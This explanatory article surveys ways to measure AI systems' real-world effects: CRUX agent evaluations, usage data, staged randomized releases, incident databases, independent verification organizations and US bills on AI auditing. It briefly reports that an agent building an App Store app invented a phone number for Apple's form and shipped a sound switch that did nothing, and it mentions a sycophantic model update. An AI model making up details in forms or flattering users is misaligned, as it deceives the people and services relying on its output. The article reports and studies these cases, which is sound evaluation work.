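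Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details.

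A pass-or-fail test would have recorded little more than a success. According to the log, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for a real one. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted.

The log also shows that building and submitting the app took only $25 of the run's total cost of about $1,000. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, partly because the researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of every 30. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its costs from $35 an hour to $3. A spammer could therefore submit apps for far less than $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about this four weeks before they published.

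*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a later CRUX study, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, a weakness that coding benchmarks would probably miss. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question themselves may be unusually hard to impress.

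Nobody can repeat these evaluations exactly, because websites and Apple's reviewers change. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but they argue that standardization is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic, and that publishing the logs at least lets others check the conclusions.

A single success is good evidence that an agent can do a task, but not of how often it will succeed. An agent with a 5% success rate is as likely to pass one attempt as an agent with a 74% success rate is to pass ten out of ten. Ten successes in ten attempts would therefore be much stronger evidence of reliability, but at $1,000 per attempt they would cost $10,000. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that a few runs can't reliably rank models, so open-world evaluations are poorly suited to testing whether benchmarks rank models correctly.

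Reading the logs also takes a lot of time. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for studying such logs, examines one CRUX research run in which agents generated 13 million tokens (words or parts of words). At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read them all. Researchers therefore depend on automated analysis, which may miss important behaviour.

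Even a perfect reading wouldn't measure impact. Apple approved the breathing app, but that doesn't mean anyone benefited from it. The study of developers on GitHub found that some app stores had many more new apps but no rise in total use.

### Usage data

Developers already know a lot about how people use their models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data: where companies deploy models, what users do in particular applications, and the resulting harms or benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some anonymized summaries of use, but disclosure is limited overall.

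Such summaries are quick and fairly cheap to produce because much of the data comes from running the service. They can also correct a forecast based on test scores. For example, Anthropic's figures suggest that chatbots have few natural opportunities to change people's votes, however persuasive they are in experiments.

The main weakness is that measuring how much people use a tool doesn't show whether they benefit from it. A developer can count how many households ask for tax advice, but usually can't see whether they follow it or pay the right amount. Heavy use might mean that a tool is valuable, that an employer requires it or that users have become dependent on it. Developers also can't easily monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

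More detailed records would let researchers answer more questions but create privacy risks, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal problems. Ziosi and colleagues consider these risks unresolved. Publishing only totals for large groups would reduce them, but might hide harm to a small group.

### Staged releases with comparison groups

Developers can learn more if they release a new model gradually. Ziosi and colleagues list gradual release among the ways to handle uncertain risks. A gradual release becomes a randomized trial if the developer chooses at random who gets the model first and records the same outcomes for them and for everyone else.

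This is fast and cheap for common outcomes. Suppose 50% of customers currently get their problem solved on the first attempt. By the standard formula, a company would need about 9,800 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 52%. A popular chatbot could reach that number within hours.

Detecting rare harms in a trial requires far more people. If one user in 100,000 has a seriously harmful conversation each week, detecting a doubling of that rate within a week would take about 2.4 million users per group. OpenAI could have run such a trial in 2025 with about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, if it could recognize the harmful conversations. A smaller company would have to run the trial for much longer or pool its data with other companies.

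A trial's findings still depend on which outcome it measures. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small share of users in April 2025, but measured whether they liked the model. A trial can also miss harm to people outside it, such as the victim of a fraudster who uses the chatbot. The comparison ends when everyone gets the new model, which may be too soon to detect whether users are losing skills. A developer could keep a small group on the old model for a year, but this would be hard to justify if the new one seemed safer.

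### Incident reports

Some harms are too rare or unexpected for a planned study to capture. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of them, much as aviation and cybersecurity bodies do in their own fields. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that contributions are voluntary and that the databases are not very compatible with each other.

A report can appear within days of a dramatic failure and costs much less than a trial, but slow or invisible harms are likely to go unreported. A patient who follows bad advice may never connect it to a later illness, and few people would report that their writing had become worse.

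A count of incidents also means little without a measure of use. Imagine that model A has 40 reported incidents in 400 million conversations and model B has 10 in 20 million. Model A has four times as many reports, but model B's rate per conversation is five times as high. Comparing these rates still assumes that both developers find the same share of their incidents. Incident reports are therefore better for discovering new kinds of harm than for ranking models, unless companies share their usage figures and detection methods.

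### Records that could link scores to outcomes

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shared repository with public descriptions of each deployment and restricted access to the outcomes. To test whether scores predict those outcomes, researchers would need at least the following:

| Record | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, tools and safeguards | To connect each outcome to the right model and setup |
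| Scores from the same tests in the same setup | To compare models from different companies |
| Number of users and tasks, and the period covered | To turn counts into rates |
| An outcome chosen in advance | To stop companies from picking the most flattering result |
| Results for similar people with another model or none | To separate the model's effect from other changes |
| Results for important groups | To find harms that an average would hide |

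Results from different organizations can be compared only if they all measure the same outcome. If one hospital counts diagnostic errors and another counts complaints, their results can't show which model is better. A repository might therefore begin with a few common uses, such as customer service, where companies can agree on what counts as a solved problem.

Pooling results would also save years. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between scores and outcomes. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, one company would need almost five years to release 29 models, while five companies together would need about a year.

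The real number would probably be higher, because successive models from one company tend to be similar. Customers also choose their models, so a model might look good because well-run firms prefer it. The best solution would be for a few large organizations to assign several models to their staff at random.

### Who would check the results

Companies have little reason to publish results that make them look bad, so someone else may need to collect or check them. One proposal is to license independent verification organizations, groups of experts that assess whether AI systems meet set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues think current plans focus too much on leading developers and catastrophic risks. They want these organizations to study AI in use, such as a tutoring program in schools, and to limit each finding to the version and setting they examined.

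The first obstacle is getting access to the developer's records of how it built and tested the model, and to the school's records of complaints and use. Kalkar and colleagues note that organizations that use AI rarely have the developer's information, and that often nobody collects the information about use. They propose that evaluators request what they need in a written plan, and that an oversight body judge whether the requests are reasonable. If a company withheld something important, the evaluators could report insufficient evidence rather than pass the system.

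To protect trade secrets, Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report only to the company, the oversight body and, when necessary, a regulator or court. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, and standards bodies would get anonymous summaries. These restrictions are sensible, but they would stop outside researchers from matching a named model's scores to its outcomes. The oversight body would have the full reports, so it could do the matching itself and publish the correlation without the underlying records.

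An evaluator's independence depends largely on who chooses and pays it. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund, which a separate administrator would use to hire evaluators. American drug companies similarly pay fees for the government's review of their products.

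A common fund wouldn't solve every problem, because qualified evaluators are scarce and many share a social circle and a view of AI risk with the companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues are all affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might benefit if demand for evaluation grows.

The cost would depend mostly on how often evaluators run studies with people. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial at that price for each of 30 new models a year would bring the total to $57 million. Large AI companies could afford that, but the trials might not finish before the next models came out. Running a few large trials and using cheaper data for the remaining models would make more sense.

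### Bills in Congress and the states

American lawmakers have begun to create a role for verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues list these measures among others:

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers need yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | The state can approve verification organizations, but nobody has to use one |
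| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Up to five organizations can assess AI systems in a voluntary pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Verification organizations could apply for a licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Licensed organizations would check the largest developers every six months |

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or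 seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Anthropic's draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act in who could be an evaluator. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Kalkar and colleagues see the same problem in credit ratings. Hashim still thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on company security.

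An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Stanciuc reports that the leaked version of that part covers some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the final version overrode state incident-reporting rules without an equally good federal replacement, researchers would lose some of the little outcome data that the law requires.

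The draft's test for blocking a model would be hard to meet, partly because capability scores are weak evidence of imminent harm. That weakness would make it difficult to stop a dangerous model in time, but it is also a reason not to let officials ban a useful model because of its score.

Neither federal proposal would reduce the uncertainty much. Both concentrate on catastrophes, which are so rare that they provide almost no outcomes to compare with test scores. Wrong medical advice and faulty code are common enough for researchers to learn within months whether a test predicted them. Connecticut's pilot may be more useful because it assesses AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies don't have to take part, but those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them.
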